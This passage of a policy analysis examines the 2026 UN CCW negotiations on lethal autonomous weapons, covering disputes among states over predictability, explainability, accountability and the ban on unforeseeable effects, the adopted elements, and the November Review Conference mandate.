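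Pakistan's argument resembles the two-part argument, but it is based on properties of the weapon rather than the deployer's understanding. Pakistan also overstates the need for explanation. If a commander deliberately loads a target profile that matches a bus, her orders and settings may prove her guilt even if nobody can explain how the munition's model works. Explanation matters more when an inquiry must decide whether a strike resulted from a hidden flaw or from a danger the commander had been warned about.

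Russia complained that it did not know what the terms meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them but would not accept a text that mentioned them without definitions. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable", but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable" because it could not tell what they would require of designers. Israel also wanted to keep only "predictable" and "reliable".

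This complaint has some basis, since "explainable" might mean that an engineer can describe how a model works in general, or that a commander can tell a family why a weapon struck their car. But it would be better to agree on definitions than to drop the subject. UNIDIR had already published definitions of predictability and understandability in 2020, and Ireland pointed out that experts in several disciplines use all four terms.

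The chair probably made agreement harder by removing "adequately". Turkey objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems. France, which supported the clause, said that complete explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Both wanted a qualifier back. Without one, a literal reader could conclude that the clause requires a certainty that no complex weapon can provide. Restoring a qualifier would let states disagree about how much predictability is enough.

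### Would a ban on unforeseeable effects be new?

The United States objected to the separate ban on using LAWS whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. It was willing to work with both concepts but called the ban unclear. It also said the ban duplicated a paragraph that already required any use of LAWS to comply with IHL, and it did not want a new prohibition on something that existing ones cover.

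Israel thought the ban went too far. It wanted to delete "anticipated" and keep to the wording of Additional Protocol I, which concerns effects that cannot be limited. It argued that attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, using the information available, but that the law doesn't separately require a weapon's effects to be foreseeable. It also considered it unrealistic for a rule to ignore that unexpected things happen in battle.

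The two objections are hard to reconcile, since a ban that adds nothing to existing law can't also create a new standard. Whether it creates one would matter if a commander and her staff had studied every report and still could not say whether a munition would hit two civilian cars or forty. On Israel's reading, she has made reasonable efforts, so her inability to foresee the effects doesn't by itself make the attack unlawful, whereas the ban would forbid it. The US view that existing law covers such cases is plausible, because proportionality already requires an estimate of civilian harm, but if that view is right, the United States would give up little by accepting the ban.

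A specific rule can also be useful when it repeats a general one, because commanders and weapons reviewers don't have to work out what the general rule implies. The ICRC pointed to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which restates general rules of IHL and adds restrictions designed for mines and booby traps. In a paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) singled out the ban on unforeseeable effects as one that states should keep.

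### Must an individual answer for every attack?

States have agreed for several years that responsibility can't pass to machines. In September they disagreed about what this requires of them.

Turkey wanted the draft to say that states "should", not "must", ensure individual accountability. It accepted that individuals can be criminally responsible for international crimes, but said it was unsettled who is responsible, and on what factual basis, when a system selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The chair replied that this difficulty was why the draft included terms such as traceability and predictability.

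Bangladesh insisted on the word "must". It feared that if nobody can attribute an unlawful act to a person, nobody can establish responsibility, and the law loses its power to deter. It did not want commanders, programmers or manufacturers to be automatically liable, but it argued that a weapon's autonomy should not protect someone who has otherwise committed a crime.

Turkey's and Bangladesh's positions are closer than their wording suggests. Turkey is right that the law is unsettled, but Bangladesh was not asking states to convict someone after every strike that goes wrong, and neither position would make a careful commander guilty.

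Other proposals would have narrowed the accountability provisions. Russia wanted to limit individual accountability to the use of weapons, which would leave out programmers and officials whose work ends before the weapon is deployed. It also regarded the duty to have investigation mechanisms as interference in states' internal affairs. The United States called such mechanisms good practice, not an obligation. Pakistan replied that each state could design its own.

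The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in March 2026, that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This claim is plausible for individual blame but less so for compensation, because a state can pay for harm that none of its soldiers could have controlled.

### What the GGE adopted in September

The chair ended the last formal sitting before adoption by proposing to stop the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline. He later dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates it to the early hours of 5 September. The adopted final report contains a set of elements. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes it as a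 non-binding text agreed by the CCW's 128 members.

According to Human Rights Watch, the group removed all references to the four properties (predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability) from the text. It also cut references to ethical considerations and to design and development, and narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening provisions that had wide support.

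Much of the rest remained. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said the elements require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and include measures on responsibility and accountability. They also require that people can understand the use of LAWS and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. The group kept the demand that people understand these weapons but dropped the properties that, according to Pakistan, make such understanding possible.

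The ban on unforeseeable effects, paragraph 32 of the draft, also seems to have survived in some form. Russia had asked the chair to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not", and in a United Nations transcript of the meeting before adoption, Turkey lists paragraph 32 among those worded with "must".

Delegations also replaced the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey stated for the record that the new phrase creates no legal standard beyond IHL and does not require constant direct control. Under that interpretation, a commander could meet the requirement by setting limits before launch.

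The definition of LAWS became more complicated. Before adoption, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The definition still covers systems that choose within a class. A munition searching for any armoured vehicle on a road would therefore be a LAWS, but one sent against a column its commander had identified might not be. Reuters reported one rights group's complaint that the definition had become weaker.

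By the last week, the draft's limits on a weapon's operation had also changed. They mentioned the scale of an operation but no longer the number of attacks, and one observer organisation asked for the earlier wording back. "Scale" could include a cap on attacks, which works even if the commander has misjudged the error rate, but states could also take it to mean only the size of the operation.

### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

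The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Before the conference, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument on the basis of those elements, including 70 CCW members, up from 66 in the count that Stop Killer Robots (2026) published in August. Those 70 states make up about 55% of the membership, enough to win a majority vote but not to reach consensus.

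States had already set out their positions at the preparatory meeting. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol and said that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not settle the open questions. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. China and the United Kingdom welcomed the GGE's report and supported a new mandate without demanding that it produce binding rules.

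The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. A News, a Turkish outlet, reported that it gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open".

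Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a Swiss broadcaster's report. Nakamitsu used "elaborate". Both "develop" and "elaborate" commit states to work on a text, but not to turn it into a treaty. A majority favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. If the new group also works by consensus, either country could block a binding recommendation in two years' time.

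The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the development and use of all others. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) adds that states should use the remaining weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles.

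A ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to write than a ban on weapons built to attack people. Designers generally know whether they built a weapon for that purpose, but its predictability depends on who uses it, where and for how long. A ban on unpredictable uses, like the one in the December draft, accounts for this better. A treaty could also prohibit some designs outright, such as those that keep learning during a mission in ways nobody can foresee.

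The ICRC also said that in October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The year before, the full Assembly had adopted resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, which reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that they can't use in compliance with IHL. The Assembly votes by majority, so one state can't block a resolution. But its disarmament resolutions don't bind states, and the 163 states that supported negotiations may not agree on how predictable a weapon must be.

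### Which parts of the argument have support?

The GGE's drafts, debates and September report show broad support for predictability and accountability as aims, but much less support for turning them into specific duties.

| Part of the argument | Support among states | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| People must consider the effects they anticipate before an attack | Broad | Whether effects that nobody can foresee make an attack unlawful by themselves |
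| Limits on targets, area and duration help people control the effects | Broad | Whether such limits should be binding duties |
| People must understand the weapon | Broad, with US reservations | Whether this is a duty of its own or only a means of complying with IHL |
| Weapons must be predictable and reliable | Many states, often with a qualifier such as "adequately" | How predictable they must be, and whether the text should use these words |
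| Weapons must be traceable and explainable | Divided | What the terms mean and what they require of designers |
| People stay responsible, and machines can't take their place | Very broad | How strictly states must investigate and ensure individual accountability |

The United States accepts much of the argument in its own policy. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires realistic testing, and it requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. It therefore addresses both prediction and responsibility, but it doesn't require a person to approve every target.

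"Appropriate" is a flexible standard. It reasonably allows a ship's missile defence to operate with less supervision than a munition over a busy road, because the risks to civilians differ. It also lets the department decide how much judgement is enough. In Geneva the United States sought similar flexibility, rejecting a requirement to understand a weapon unless the text tied it to existing rules on attacks.

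A treaty could leave commanders as free as the directive does to adapt their limits to each mission. The commander on the road might choose limits of twelve minutes and two attacks under either the directive or the ICRC's proposed treaty. But her government can change the directive whenever it likes, while changing a treaty would require other states to agree.
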